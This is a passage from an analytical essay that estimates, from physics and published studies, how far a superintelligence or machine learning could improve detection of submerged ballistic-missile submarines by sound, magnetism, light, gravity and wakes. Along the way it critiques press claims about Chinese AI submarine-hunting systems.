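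Carroll accepts that knowing the Core Theory does not bring an understanding of the higher-level theories that describe materials, fluids or living things. This objection applies especially well to a superintelligence, since a much better scientist would be much better at working out the consequences of known laws. The unknown-unknowns argument is therefore nearly as strong without any appeal to new laws.

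The limits on carriers answer part of the objection, because a surprising effect can get past a limit derived from one mechanism but not a limit that holds for every mechanism. Before 1986, many physicists thought that superconductivity could not survive much above 30 kelvin. They based this on an approximate theory of one mechanism, in which crystal vibrations bind electrons into pairs. The copper oxides discovered that year exceeded the limit, apparently by a different mechanism, but they did not violate conservation of energy or let a signal through a material that absorbs it.

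The limits on detecting a submarine by its gravity or neutrinos are among the firmest, because no unnoticed property can change its mass, and the power of its reactor largely fixes how many neutrinos it emits. The limits set by seawater's absorption of light and radio waves are nearly as firm, because people have measured that absorption directly instead of deducing it from a theory. A surprising material might make a better sensor for any of these signals, as ordinary superconductors did for magnetism, but the size of the signal is already known.

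Noise floors are a less firm constraint, because some of the noise that hides a submarine can be predicted and subtracted. If a second magnetometer, far from the submarine, records the same natural fluctuation, the searcher can subtract it, and a better model of the ocean might allow the same with part of the background sound. Noise that is truly random or too local to measure can't be removed this way. Nobody knows how much of the ocean's noise is of that kind, so an estimate that treats today's noise floor as fixed will somewhat overstate how well submarines can hide.

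Water motion and released matter leave the most room for new detection methods. The equations of fluid flow date from the nineteenth century, but predicting how a wake spreads through layered, moving seawater remains difficult, and modeling the sea's chemistry and biology is harder still. Some plankton flash when something disturbs the water, so a passing hull can trigger light powered by the plankton's own stored energy. An estimate based only on what the submarine gives off would miss this light.

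Seawater absorbs light from plankton as it does any other light. An undiscovered effect of this sort would have to happen near the surface or a sensor, or last long enough for a searcher to come across it. A trace that lasted for hours would be easier to find, but it would mostly reveal where the submarine had been.

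## What a submerged submarine gives off and how quickly it fades

Short formulas and a few measured numbers are enough to estimate most of these limits. The example here is a boat the size of the Columbia class, about 170 metres long and 13 metres across, moving at 5 metres a second (10 knots) at a depth of 100 metres. On patrol it would probably go slower and could go deeper, and either change would weaken most of its signals.

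### Radio, radar and laser light

A radio wave in salt water drives electric currents, which turn its energy into heat. Its strength drops to 37% over a distance called the skin depth, which in seawater is about

250 / √*f* metres,

where *f* is the frequency in hertz. The skin depth is 25 metres at 100 hertz, 2.5 metres at 10,000 hertz and a few millimetres at the frequencies that radar satellites use. A 10,000-hertz signal from 100 metres down crosses 40 skin depths and reaches the surface with about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ of its original strength. A receiver a thousand times more sensitive would pick it up from only 17 metres deeper.

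Very low frequencies do get through seawater, since the skin depth at 10 hertz is about 80 metres. But nobody can aim waves that long, so a searcher has to work with the field close to a large coil. *China's test flight of a giant coil array* (Chen, 2026) describes an airborne system of this kind meant for hunting submarines. In the version that geologists use to look for ore, a pulse in the coil sets up currents in a buried conductor, and the aircraft measures the field from those currents. The coil's field weakens with the cube of the distance on the way down, and the field from a compact target does the same on the way back, so the echo weakens with the sixth power. To reach ten times as far, the system would need a million times the signal. Seawater also conducts, so it adds its own echo.

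Blue-green light fades more slowly. Clear open ocean removes about 3% of it per metre, so a laser pulse that travels 100 metres down and back up keeps about 0.25% of its light. From 200 metres down it keeps about six millionths, and every further 50 metres of depth cuts that by another factor of 20. Murky coastal water can remove 20% per metre, so no useful light returns from 100 metres down.

Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, calculates what a satellite would need to detect a submarine by laser. Each pulse needs about one joule for the returning light to be detectable. The satellite moves at about 7 kilometres a second, so putting three pulses on a hull 10 metres wide takes about 2,000 pulses a second, or two kilowatts of laser light. This produces only a single line of spots. A 170-metre hull at a random angle spans about 110 metres across such a line on average, so one satellite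 would need more than two years to search 20 million square miles once, even if it never passed over land or cloud. Searching the area daily would take about 800 satellites. Clouds cover 50% to nearly 80% of the Taiwan Strait, according to figures Stefanick cites. Any other object 10 metres across would also produce a false contact.

Cheap satellites would ease this limit in roughly the top 200 metres of clear water. They would help much less below that, because the loss of light grows exponentially with depth and soon exceeds what any plausible laser could overcome.

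### The magnetic field of the hull

A steel hull in the Earth's magnetic field becomes a weak magnet. From several hull lengths away it acts like a small bar magnet, or dipole, with a field of about

*B* = 10⁻⁷ × *m* / *r*³ tesla,

where *r* is the distance in metres and *m* is the magnetic moment, the overall strength of the magnet in ampere square metres. In line with the magnet's axis the field is twice as strong. The Earth's own field is about 50,000 nanotesla (billionths of a tesla). A submarine's field at useful distances is so much smaller that physicists measure it in picotesla, which are a thousand times smaller than nanotesla, or in femtotesla, a thousand times smaller again.

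Navies do not publish their submarines' magnetic moments. Coy (2025), in *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare*, calculated about 1.7 million for a Columbia-class hull with nothing done to cancel its magnetism. A moment of 100,000 would mean the navy had cancelled about 94% of that.

| Distance | Field, moment of 100,000 | Field, moment of 1.7 million |
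|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 10 picotesla (0.01 nanotesla) | 170 picotesla |
| 3 km | 0.4 picotesla | 6 picotesla |
| 10 km | 0.01 picotesla (10 femtotesla) | 0.17 picotesla |

One hull has 17 times the moment of the other, but it produces the same field at only 2.6 times the distance.

Because of the same cube law, a magnetometer with a thousandth of the noise has at most ten times the range, and natural variation in the magnetic field cuts that gain much further. Electric currents high in the atmosphere change the Earth's field, magnetised rocks distort it, and swell changes it by moving salt water through it. *Quantifying the advantage of vector over scalar magnetic sensor networks* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts typical marine noise at hundreds of picotesla. Processing removes some of this noise, but in an airborne test against a surface ship that Coy cites, random fluctuations of about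 10 picotesla remained after compensation and noise suppression. The sensor was a SQUID, a superconducting loop whose own noise can be as low as about one femtotesla, a ten-thousandth of what remained.

If a sensor and its environment each contribute 10 picotesla of independent noise, the total is about 14 picotesla. Making the sensor a thousand times quieter would reduce the total to about 10 picotesla and increase the detection range by about 12%.

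Noise is a bigger problem at greater distances. The submarine's magnetic disturbance is wider there, so an aircraft takes longer to cross it and the signal changes more slowly. Slow natural variations in the field are larger than fast ones. A submarine can't be detected magnetically from orbit, because the hull with a magnetic moment of 1.7 million ampere-square metres would produce a field of only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ tesla at 400 kilometres.

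### What quantum magnetometers add

Aircraft already carry quantum magnetometers, which are often described as a future threat to submarines. Coy points out that CAE's submarine detector, which measures helium atoms, is a quantum device. Its own noise is between 0.3 and 1 picotesla in a one-hertz band, and CAE claims a range of 1,200 metres. At that distance, the hull with a magnetic moment of 1.7 million ampere-square-metres would produce a field of about 100 picotesla, and the hull with a moment of 100,000 would produce about 6. Both signals are well above the sensor's own noise, so something else must already be limiting the range.

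Of the alternatives, sensors that use flaws in diamond are about as noisy as the helium device. One type of alkali-vapour sensor is thousands of times quieter, but it needs shielding and responds only to a limited range of fields. Cold-atom and trapped-ion sensors are now about a hundred times noisier than the helium device. In *Schrodinger's Technology is Here and Not*, a dissertation on quantum sensing and deterrence, Rand (2023) expects gradual improvement over the next ten years.

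Stefanick traces a more alarming figure, detection at 6 kilometres, to the European Leadership Network's *Quantum Technology and Submarine Near-Invulnerability* (2020). At that distance, the hull with a magnetic moment of 1.7 million ampere-square-metres produces about 0.8 picotesla, so the searcher would have to cut the leftover noise in Coy's example about thirteenfold. That is plausible in some offshore waters, where subtracting the readings of a second, distant magnetometer works well. In others, the field varies so much from place to place that the second instrument has to be within a kilometre of the first, where it may also detect the submarine.

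9DASHLINE's *Quantum Sensors and Submarine Invulnerability* (2023) warns against assuming slow progress. In the 1970s, engineers set out to cut an aircraft's radar reflection by a factor of 10,000 and succeeded with the F-117. But radar range varies with the fourth root of the reflection, so the distance at which a given radar could detect the aircraft fell only about tenfold. A 10,000-fold improvement in magnetic detection would extend its range about twentyfold, and only if magnetic noise from the sea and sky fell as much as the sensor's own noise.

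Even with a 10-kilometre detection range, which Coy treats as the near-term maximum, covering the world's oceans would take an enormous network. Coy cites a Rand figure of about a million floating detectors, roughly the number of circles with a 10-kilometre radius needed to cover the oceans. Magnetometers make more sense in a strait or a shallow bay. Li and colleagues modelled seabed networks of 72 to 288 sensors tracking a surface vessel in 24 metres of water. Sensors that measured the direction of the magnetic field as well as its strength outperformed simpler ones by more than a factor of three, and one of them could locate a target, a task that would take at least three simple sensors. This improves tracking within the network but does little to extend the range of each sensor.

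### Recent Chinese magnetometer claims

China has announced several magnetic sensors since 2025. The Quantum Insider's *China Tests Drone-Mounted Quantum Sensor That Could Reshape Submarine Detection* (2025) describes a quantum magnetometer that hung from a drone on a 20-metre cable and surveyed a patch of sea 400 by 300 metres near Weihai. Its accuracy was 2.5 nanotesla before correction and 0.85 after. The hull with a magnetic moment of 1.7 million ampere-square-metres produces a field of 0.85 nanotesla at about 600 metres, and a searcher who knew the expected shape of the disturbance might detect it from somewhat farther away. Existing detectors already reach at least that far, so the advance is that a small drone could carry the instrument.

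*Эффект Холла. Охота на Пентагон. Китай нашел оружие против новейших субмарин США* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, makes a similar claim more dramatically. It reports that a Chinese chip 20 micrometres in size can reveal a submarine from half a kilometre. This is physically possible, since a hull with a magnetic moment of 1.7 million A·m² produces more than a nanotesla at that distance. But if the submarine were 300 metres down, a chip at the surface would cover a circle with a radius of only 400 metres, and a search area of 20 million square miles would take about 100 million chips. Each would also need power and a radio, and would have to survive the weather.

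The most impressive demonstration was on a buried power cable. *我国海缆巡检成功实现量子磁测实战应用* (孔, 2026), a November 2026 report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes a one-day inspection of 25.7 kilometres of cable with a quantum magnetometer that can work through about 100 metres of seawater and silt and locate a cable to within metres. A drone carried the instrument over the deep water and tidal flats, and a robot dog checked the section on land. A power cable is a much easier target than a submarine because it stays where its owner laid it, its current alternates at a known frequency that a filter can pick out, and the field of a long conductor fades more slowly with distance than that of a compact magnet.

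This evidence is consistent with Sanchez's conclusion that quantum sensors do not address what limits magnetic detection. A superintelligence trying to extend the detection range would gain more from predicting the natural field better than from improving the sensor.

### Electric fields and gravity

Different metals on a hull form a weak battery in salt water. Stefanick estimates that a searcher could distinguish the resulting electric field from natural noise at a range of tens of metres, which makes it useful for naval mines and hardly anything else.

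Nothing blocks gravity, and *Quantum Sensing and the Future of Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests that quantum gravimeters could reveal large objects around the seabed. But a hovering submarine weighs exactly as much as the water it displaces, so its net mass anomaly is zero. Its gravity signal therefore lacks the part that would fade slowest, with the square of distance.

A submarine has a small net gravitational effect because its centre of mass lies below the centre of the water it displaces, which keeps it upright. If the gap is 30 centimetres, the net pull at one kilometre is about 10⁻¹² metres per second squared (m/s²), a ten-trillionth of the Earth's gravity. Good portable gravimeters can detect changes of about 10⁻⁸ m/s². A tide that raises the sea by one metre changes gravity at the surface by about 4 × 10⁻⁷ m/s², and the motion of a ship or aircraft subjects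 its instruments to far larger accelerations. Stefanick adds that a gravimeter would have to distinguish a submarine from seabed features such as the sand waves of the Taiwan Strait, which can be more than 15 metres high.

### Sound

Sound is the only signal from a submarine that regularly travels for many kilometres. Engineers summarise passive listening in the sonar equation, which says that a detection is possible when

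*SL* − *TL* − *NL* + *AG* ≥ *DT*.

The terms are in decibels, a scale on which each 10 decibels is a tenfold change in power. *SL* is the strength of the source, *TL* the sound lost on the way, *NL* the background noise, *AG* the gain from combining many underwater microphones, and *DT* the margin needed to keep false alarms rare.

Sound that spreads in all directions loses 20 decibels for every tenfold increase in distance. If the source is at 110 decibels, the noise at 70, the array gain 20 and the margin zero, the listener can detect the source after a loss of up to 60 decibels, which corresponds to a distance of one kilometre. Sound trapped between the surface and the seabed, or in a deep layer that keeps bending it back, loses only about 10 decibels per tenfold increase. Absorption adds about one decibel per kilometre at 10,000 hertz and almost nothing at 100 hertz, so low-frequency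 sound can cross an ocean.

When sound fades that slowly with distance, a 10-decibel change in noise changes the detection range tenfold. Real conditions vary by more than 10 decibels. Stefanick cites measurements showing that noise in the deep South China Sea varied by a factor of 100 between winter and summer, and others near Hainan in which the loss changed by 20 to 30 decibels with a small change in direction. Noise in the Barents Sea has risen by about 10 decibels a decade as shipping has increased.

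Stefanick also reports a Chinese naval study of how far away American sonar could detect Chinese submarines near the Miyako Strait, south of Okinawa. A microphone array towed by a ship would detect a slow submarine at 1 to 6 kilometres, and a large seabed array would detect one at 5 to 63 kilometres. The seabed array would detect a fast submarine at 50 to 90 kilometres. American SSBNs are quieter than these Chinese submarines, so the detection distances for them should be shorter.

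Existing microphones can already pick up the sea's background noise, so more sensitive ones would help little, but adding more microphones does help. Each doubling of their number improves the signal-to-noise ratio by at most 3 decibels, and only while the sound stays in step across the whole array, which the moving ocean eventually prevents. The remaining way to improve detection is to process the recordings better, and the relevant evidence there is how well machine learning has done so far.

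Active sonar can detect a submarine with quiet machinery because it sends out a pulse and listens for the echo. A hull 170 metres long is hard to hide from a strong pulse, even with sound-absorbing tiles. But the sound spreads on the way out and again on the way back, so a pulse ten times as powerful reaches at best 1.8 times as far when sound spreads in all directions. A stronger pulse also produces stronger echoes from the seabed and the waves, and once those echoes are the main background, making the pulse louder does not help. A 10,000-hertz sonar in the Yellow Sea typically has a range of 3.5 to 5 kilometres, and the submarine can hear the pulse from much farther away and leave.

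Almost none of this sound gets into the air, so an aircraft or satellite has no acoustic signal to listen for. According to Stefanick, the exceptions are sources very near the surface that vibrate at around one cycle a second.

### Waves on the surface

A moving ship makes a V-shaped pattern of waves called the Kelvin wake, and so does a submarine moving near the surface. *Excitation of ship waves by a submerged object* (Arzhannikov and Kotelnikov, 2016) solves the case of a submerged ball and separates the result into the wake and a "Bernoulli hump" in the water above the ball.

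The wake weakens extremely fast with depth. Waves that keep pace with a boat moving at speed *U* have a length of at most 2π*U*²/*g*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 5 metres a second that is 16 metres. The motion in a water wave dies away exponentially with depth over a distance set by its length, and the same rule limits how strongly a deep object can excite the wave. A boat at depth *h* therefore makes waves that are weaker by a factor of about

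exp(−*gh*/*U*²).

At 5 metres a second and a depth of 100 metres, the factor is about 10⁻¹⁷. A boat that would make a one-metre wave at the surface then makes one much smaller than an atomic nucleus. At 10 metres a second and the same depth, the factor is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, so the wave is about a twentieth of a millimetre high. This is why radar can sometimes detect a fast, shallow submarine, and why detecting one is little evidence that radar could detect an SSBN on patrol.

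Some Chinese researchers look for the wake's magnetic field instead of its height. 19FortyFive's *China's Quantum and Kelvin Wake Sensors Could Change Submarine Warfare* describes this as one of two Chinese claims that could cause problems for American submarines, but does not conclude that either makes them obsolete. Salt water conducts electricity, so it produces a small magnetic field when it moves through the Earth's field. *Vessel Length Estimation from Magnetic Wake Signature* (2025) uses a model of this effect to estimate a vessel's length. Because the waves produce the magnetic signal, the factor of 10⁻¹⁷ for a slow boat at 100 metres applies to that signal as well.

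The hump does not fade exponentially as the waves do, because it is a patch of disturbed water that travels with the boat. For the Columbia-sized boat, a rough calculation gives a change in water level of about 4 millimetres, spread over a couple of hundred metres. With the boat at a depth of 200 metres, the change would be under a millimetre. Ordinary swell of a similar length can be hundreds of times higher, but it moves at 15 metres a second or more, while the hump moves at the speed of the boat. Very precise repeated maps of the sea's height could therefore in principle separate the two. However, no existing satellite measures height that finely over such small areas, and changes in air pressure and deeper currents also move the surface by millimetres.

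### Layers, wakes and traces

The calculation for surface waves treats the sea as uniform, but the real ocean has warm, light water lying over cold, dense water. The densities differ by only one or two parts in a thousand, so gravity pulls a displaced layer back very weakly. Replacing *g* in the exponential with a value 500 times smaller reduces the exponent from 39 to less than 0.1, which removes nearly all the suppression. A deep, slow submarine therefore makes internal waves, which travel along the boundaries between layers, far more easily than it makes surface waves.

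How much of a submarine's wake reaches the surface depends on how the water's density changes with depth. *Disk wakes in nonlinear stratification* (2022) simulated the flow behind a disk and found one family of waves that appeared only where the density changed unevenly with depth. The waves died away outside the layer where the density changed. In some places, two types of wave left similar patterns, which makes it harder to infer the source from the pattern.

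An internal wave half a metre high lifts the surface by only about a millimetre. Its currents are more useful for detection because they bunch up the small ripples that reflect radar. American and Soviet researchers studied this effect from the 1970s onwards, and Stefanick describes many radar images in which changes in water depth and underwater currents showed at the surface. He found no evidence that radar could reliably search the open ocean for slow, deep boats, and he cites a Chinese simulation in which the chance of detection fell sharply when the submarine was slower or deeper, or the wind was strong. The main competing signal comes from natural internal waves, which often move the layers of water by several metres.

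The effect of heat is easier to bound. Suppose the reactor and machinery release 30 megawatts into the sea while the submarine travels at 5 metres a second, which is 6 megajoules per metre. Spread through a wake 50 metres wide and 20 metres deep, that heat warms the water by about 0.0015 degrees. In typical stratified water, the warmed wake would rise only a few centimetres before reaching water of its own density, and infrared cameras detect only the top fraction of a millimetre of the sea. The submarine's stirring has a larger effect. If it moves water 10 metres up through a layer where the temperature changes by 0.05 degrees per metre, that water is half a degree colder than its surroundings.

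Chemical traces fade by dilution. Antifouling paint typically releases around 10 micrograms of copper per square centimetre per day, or about 600 grams a day from a hull with a surface of 6,000 square metres. In the same wake, this adds about 1.4 nanograms of copper to each litre of seawater, which already contains several tens of nanograms. A synthetic compound with no natural source would not have that background, and chemists can detect some of these compounds in tiny amounts. However, other ships use similar paints, and a sampler has to be inside the wake to collect any traces.

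Light from disturbed plankton has one advantage over a laser because it only has to travel one way. In clear water, about 5% of it would reach the surface from a depth of 100 metres, but it would be blurred over a wide patch and would have to be distinguished from moonlight and from the light of plankton disturbed by something else.

The table below lists the signals from a quiet submarine moving slowly at a depth of 100 metres or more. It leaves out neutrinos because water barely weakens them; they are instead hard to detect.

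| Carrier | How the signal fades | Main background | Approximate reach | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio and radar | Exponentially, over 250/√*f* metres | Receiver and atmospheric noise | Metres to tens of metres | Physical law |
| Laser light | Exponentially, both ways | Cloud, scattered light, other objects | About 200 m down in clear water | Instrument, then physical law |
| Magnetic field | Cube of distance | Natural field, swell, rocks | 1 to 3 km | Environment |
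| Electric field | Steeply | Natural currents | Tens of metres | Environment |
| Gravity | Cube of distance, with no net mass | Waves, seabed, vibration | Tens of metres at best | Physical law |
| Machinery sound | Square of distance or slower | Ships, wind, animals | About 1 km to tens of km | Environment |
| Sonar echo | Fourth power or slower | Echoes from seabed and waves | Several km | Environment and instrument |
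| Surface waves | exp(−*gh*/*U*²) | Ordinary waves | None | Physical law |
| Internal waves and turbulence | No simple rule | Natural internal waves | Unsettled | Environment |
| Heat, chemicals, plankton light | Dilution or absorption | Natural variation, other ships | Mostly inside the wake | Environment and instrument |

### Where an unnoticed effect could still hide

A superintelligence would find very little new in the rows that depend on physical law. It has the most room for discovery in the wake, because the ocean can add energy of its own, as it does when plankton flash. A hull that stirs a layer of water already close to turning over, or disturbs animals that then signal to one another, might set off a response much larger than its own disturbance. The magnetic field from the moving water may also matter. A current of one centimetre a second across 100 metres could produce up to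 about 0.2 nanotesla close by, comparable to the hull's own field at a kilometre. Natural currents also produce magnetic fields, often stronger ones.

To look for such an effect, a navy could moor instruments across a patch of sea to measure temperature, salinity, currents, magnetism, chemistry and marine life, and send one of its own submarines past them on some runs but not others. It would choose those runs at random and not tell the analysts which they were. The random order would guard against mistaking the effects of weather or time of day for those of a submarine.

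Such a trial would need few runs under any one set of conditions. If background readings are normally distributed, a detector that gives only one false alarm in 100,000 readings has to ignore anything less than about 4.3 standard deviations above the background average. An effect that reliably passed that threshold would average about six standard deviations and would stand out within a handful of runs. An effect that took thousands of runs to establish would be too weak for finding submarines, unless a searcher could combine a great many readings while the boat was still nearby.

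Testing is expensive because depth, speed, season, sea state, layering and local marine life all matter, and ten settings of each would make a million combinations. A good theory of the wake would cut that number drastically, and a much better scientist would probably help most by developing one. The scientist would still need instruments that could measure the right quantity, and a null result off Hawaii in summer would not rule out an effect in the Norwegian Sea in winter.

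## What machine learning has added to submarine detection so far

The best remaining hope of hearing a quiet submarine from farther away is to analyse the recordings better. In Breaking Defense's *Transparent Sea*, Bryan Clark, a former submariner at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that submarine hunters have used AI algorithms for about a decade. Sidharth Kaushal of Britain's Royal United Services Institute says good sensors have existed for a long time and the difficulty is sifting their data. Part of the benefit is therefore saved labour, because a program can monitor every sensor at once without getting tired. This alone does not let it detect a fainter submarine than an alert operator could.

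### How a network classifies ship noise

For *UniqueShip*, Hashemi, Stout and colleagues (2026) used recordings from two hydrophones (underwater microphones) about 100 metres down in the Strait of Georgia, on Canada's Pacific coast. They cut the sound into five-second clips, and each clip into overlapping windows of about a fortieth of a second. They used a Fourier transform to calculate the sound's power at each frequency in each window. The results, placed side by side, form a spectrogram, a picture with time on one axis, frequency on the other and power shown as brightness. A pump running at constant speed appears as a steady line, and a propeller as a broad band that pulses as the blades turn.

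A neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers, then turns the picture into a probability for each type of ship. During training, an algorithm changes those numbers to reduce the network's errors on clips whose ship type is already known. Here, the known types came from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), in which ships broadcast their identity and position by radio transponder.

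Results depend heavily on how researchers choose the test clips. Soti, Sone and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Deployable Underwater Vessel Classification*, trained a small network on ShipsEar, about three hours of recordings from a Spanish port, and it classified 99% of the test clips correctly. They distrusted this result because they could not check whether clips from the same recording were in both the training and test sets. On DeepShip, a 47-hour Canadian collection where they could keep each recording in only one set, a similar network had an F1 score of 0.72. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and wrongly assigned clips. A network with 71 times as many parameters did no better.

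Hashemi and colleagues measured how much this kind of overlap inflates the results. They trained networks to sort clips into four types of ship or no ship. The network that did best without overlap was 82.6% accurate when the same ships appeared in training and testing, but 66.5% accurate on ships that were not in its training data. Random guessing would be 20% accurate. Removing the overlap from an older dataset cut accuracy from 89% to 42%. Even the 66.5% was measured on ships within 2 kilometres of the same two hydrophones, so it does not show how accurate the network would be in other waters.

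A navy might also want to recognise a particular submarine it has recorded before. *ONCship* (Cao, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested this kind of recognition on surface ships. The networks' top guess was the right ship about 53% of the time, and the right ship was among their top five guesses nearly 69% of the time.

### What the public recordings leave out

Cao and colleagues compare seven public datasets, including their own. Four come from the same Canadian observatory and contain mostly tugs, cargo ships, ferries and other surface vessels. A submerged submarine does not broadcast on AIS, so it would not be labelled as a ship. *UniqueShip* counts a clip as background if no ship is within 8 kilometres, so if a submarine had passed, a network trained on that clip would have learned to classify it as background.

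A network that does well on these recordings may therefore have learned little that would help it find an SSBN. A large cargo ship radiates roughly 180 decibels, much of it from bubbles that collapse around its propeller. A slow, deep submarine avoids making such bubbles. If it radiated 110 decibels, the figure in the earlier sonar example, it would emit one ten-millionth of the cargo ship's sound power.

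Longer recordings would not fully make up for having too few submarines in the training data. Hashemi and colleagues found that doubling the number of ships in training raised accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points, while doubling the hours of sound raised it by about one. The world has only about 45 SSBNs, and no navy has good recordings of all of them. Submarines of the same class sound alike, though, so a navy might need fewer examples than someone classifying merchant ships.

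### Simulated targets below the noise

Researchers without submarine recordings can simulate them. In *From Signals to Evidence*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated artificial ship noise, calculated how it would travel through a simulated sea to a ring of 32 hydrophones, and added background noise. The background came from real ocean recordings below 250 hertz and was computer-generated above that. A neural network processed each two-minute recording and passed the result to a language model, which reported whether a target was present and where.

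Li and colleagues' system detected all 1,440 targets and gave no false alarms in 288 recordings without a target. In the hardest cases the signal-to-noise ratio was −30 decibels, meaning the target had a thousandth of the noise's power. Ordinary processing can recover much of that difference, which makes the result less remarkable. Combining 32 hydrophones gains up to 15 decibels, and dividing a 1,000-hertz band into half-hertz slices cuts the noise competing with a steady tone by about 33 decibels. If a dozen equal tones carried all the target's power, each would be 11 decibels weaker than the total, but with both gains it would still be about 7 decibels above the noise in its slice. The researchers did not compare their system with a conventional detector.

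The system may also have memorised its surroundings, since training and testing used the same model sea and the same 96 target positions. It gave exactly the right bearing for 1,420 of the 1,440 targets and was wrong by exactly 15 degrees, the spacing between the positions, for the other 20. Its distance estimates were off by 8.8 kilometres on average, which is worse than the 6.8 kilometres that always guessing 7.5 would have given. The targets were 3 to 25 kilometres away, but the researchers set the signal-to-noise ratio separately from the distance, so the results don't show that the system could detect a target at 25 kilometres.

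Having no false alarms in 288 recordings doesn't prove much either. By the rule of thumb used earlier, the true false alarm rate could still be about 1%, which would produce about 2,000 false alarms in one sweep of 200,000 empty ten-mile squares.

### Converting decibels into range

In the sonar equation, a gain of *G* decibels from better processing lets the listener tolerate *G* more decibels of loss on the way from the submarine. If sound loses *k* decibels for each tenfold increase in distance, the range therefore grows by a factor of

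10^(*G*/*k*).

As before, *k* is 20 when sound spreads in all directions (spherical spreading) and 10 when the surface and seabed trap it (cylindrical spreading). For a magnetic field, which weakens with the cube of distance, *k* is 60.

| Gain from processing | Range, spherical spreading | Range, cylindrical spreading | Range, magnetic field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 dB | × 1.1 | × 1.3 | × 1.04 |
| 3 dB | × 1.4 | × 2 | × 1.12 |
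| 6 dB | × 2 | × 4 | × 1.26 |
| 10 dB | × 3.2 | × 10 | × 1.5 |

If a hydrophone can detect a submarine at 5 kilometres, a gain of 3 decibels extends that range to 7 kilometres under spherical spreading or 10 under cylindrical spreading. This would cut the number of hydrophones needed to cover 20 million square miles from about 660,000 to 330,000 or 165,000 respectively, which would still be an enormous network.

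Under favourable conditions, a learning system can realistically gain three decibels. Anders, Kothari and Buehrer (2025), in *On the Ability of Deep Learning to Detect Signals with Unknown Parameters*, compared neural networks with standard tests on simulated radio signals in random noise. For a pure tone, the best network needed nearly 3 decibels less signal than the standard test. On one of two more complex signals, it barely beat a detector that adds up the received energy, and on the other it did not beat it at all. Some of the gain on the tone probably came from prior knowledge, since every training tone was close to an expected frequency, while the standard test searched all frequencies.

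Anders and colleagues also plotted a ceiling, the performance of a matched filter, which compares the recording with an exact copy of the expected signal. In purely random noise no detector can do better. Its signal-to-noise ratio is

2*E*/*N*₀,

where *E* is the signal's energy in the recording and *N*₀ is the noise power per hertz. A cleverer algorithm changes neither number. To raise the ceiling, a searcher has to record for longer, add hydrophones, or predict part of the noise and subtract it.

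Stefanick thinks better processing generally cannot make up for quieter submarines and a noisier sea, and notes that passive detection ranges seem to be shrinking for all submarines despite better processing. Noise in the Barents Sea has been rising fast enough that three years of extra shipping would cancel a 3-decibel gain. Gains of this size fit Sanchez's judgement that AI will improve passive sonar only gradually.

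### Finding a dipole in magnetic noise

A magnetometer on an aircraft produces a single line of readings over time. As the aircraft flies past a submarine in a straight line, the hull's dipole field adds a disturbance of the form

(*a* + *bw* + *cw*²) / (1 + *w*²)^(5/2),

where *w* is the distance along the track from the closest point, divided by the distance at that point. The numbers *a*, *b* and *c* depend on the strength and direction of the hull's magnetism. The result is a bump, a dip or one after the other. An aircraft flying at 100 metres a second and passing 600 metres from the hull would record it for about ten seconds.

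A conventional magnetic detector looks for a dipole curve and works well if the noise is random and steady. Real magnetic noise includes spikes, slow drifts and the aircraft's own field, and machine learning can help most in these conditions. One approach is to add calculated dipole curves to some recordings of noise and train a network to tell which recordings contain one.

Another approach needs no examples of submarines. *Self-Supervised Marine Noise Learning with Sparse Autoencoder Network* describes a network that learns to reproduce ordinary magnetic noise at sea. When a new recording contains something else, the network reproduces it badly, and a large error counts as a detection. On data from sea trials it was 93.61% accurate. That figure does not separate false alarms from missed targets, but if the network erred that often on empty water, it would produce nearly 13,000 false alarms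 in a sweep of 200,000 squares.

The detector in *Detection of weak signals under arbitrary noise distributions* (2026) also learns from noise alone. It learns how often extreme readings occur, then gives them less weight. The test data included real magnetic readings with geomagnetic spikes. *A self supervised method of suppressing interference* (2025) uses machine learning to remove the aircraft's own magnetic field, and in real flights it did so better than earlier methods.

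Machine learning could also help distinguish submarines from metal on the seabed. According to Breaking Defense, even modern magnetic detectors register so many shipwrecks that they are useful only within a mile. The trade publication Ocean Science & Technology describes MAGNETO, a project intended for the US Navy that compares a magnetic signal with earlier detections to decide whether a submarine is present and, if so, identify its type. AFCEA, a military electronics association, reports that magnetic sensors are used less than before because detecting submarines with them is so difficult, and that submarines now give off a smaller signal because they cancel more of their hulls' magnetism.

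### The simulation behind the 5% figure

In 2025 several news outlets reported that Chinese AI could cut a submarine's chance of escape to 5%, a figure from a paper by Meng Hao and others at the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute. Chen's *AI could cut a submarine's survival chance to 5%* describes a system that combines temperature and salinity measurements with data from helicopter-dropped sonar buoys, underwater sensors and radar, then decides where to search next.

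The outlets gave the number different meanings. In Chen's article, one submarine in 20 would escape both detection and attack. DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) reports that the system located the target in about 95% of computer simulations. heise online's *Only 5 percent chance of escape* gives the same result but then describes 5% as a submarine's chance of surviving after the system has found it. DW's version is the narrowest, since it covers only simulated detection, not a test at sea or an attack.

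A simulation like this has to assume how far away each buoy can detect the submarine. The AI then decides where to put the buoys and how to respond when the submarine zigzags or releases a decoy. Those decisions can make a search much more efficient, but the simulation doesn't test whether a real buoy would detect a real SSBN. Neither DW nor heise online gives the assumed detection range, the number of buoys or the size of the search area.

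The search area matters most for nuclear deterrence. Even if the simulated helicopter had a 95% chance of finding a submarine somewhere within 10,000 square kilometres, it would first have to be in the right area, and twenty million square miles contain about 5,000 areas of that size. Stefanick notes that most anti-submarine forces exist to protect ships and land targets from attack submarines, which is a different job from finding SSBNs across an ocean. *Requirements of Anti-submarine Decision Aid System for Shipborne Helicopter* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2023), published in the same journal, also discusses an aid for the crew of a ship-based helicopter.

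Paul Schmitt, a naval warfare specialist affiliated with the US Naval War College, told DW that AI could make submarine hunting more successful but that a fully networked system currently seemed optimistic. The original newspaper story also warrants caution. Pekingnology's *Some Troubled Science Reporting at South China Morning Post*, published before that story, criticises the newspaper for basing military science stories on single Chinese papers and treating early designs as finished equipment, including a "deep-sea" cable cutter that researchers had tested only in a water tank.

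### Better inference from known signatures

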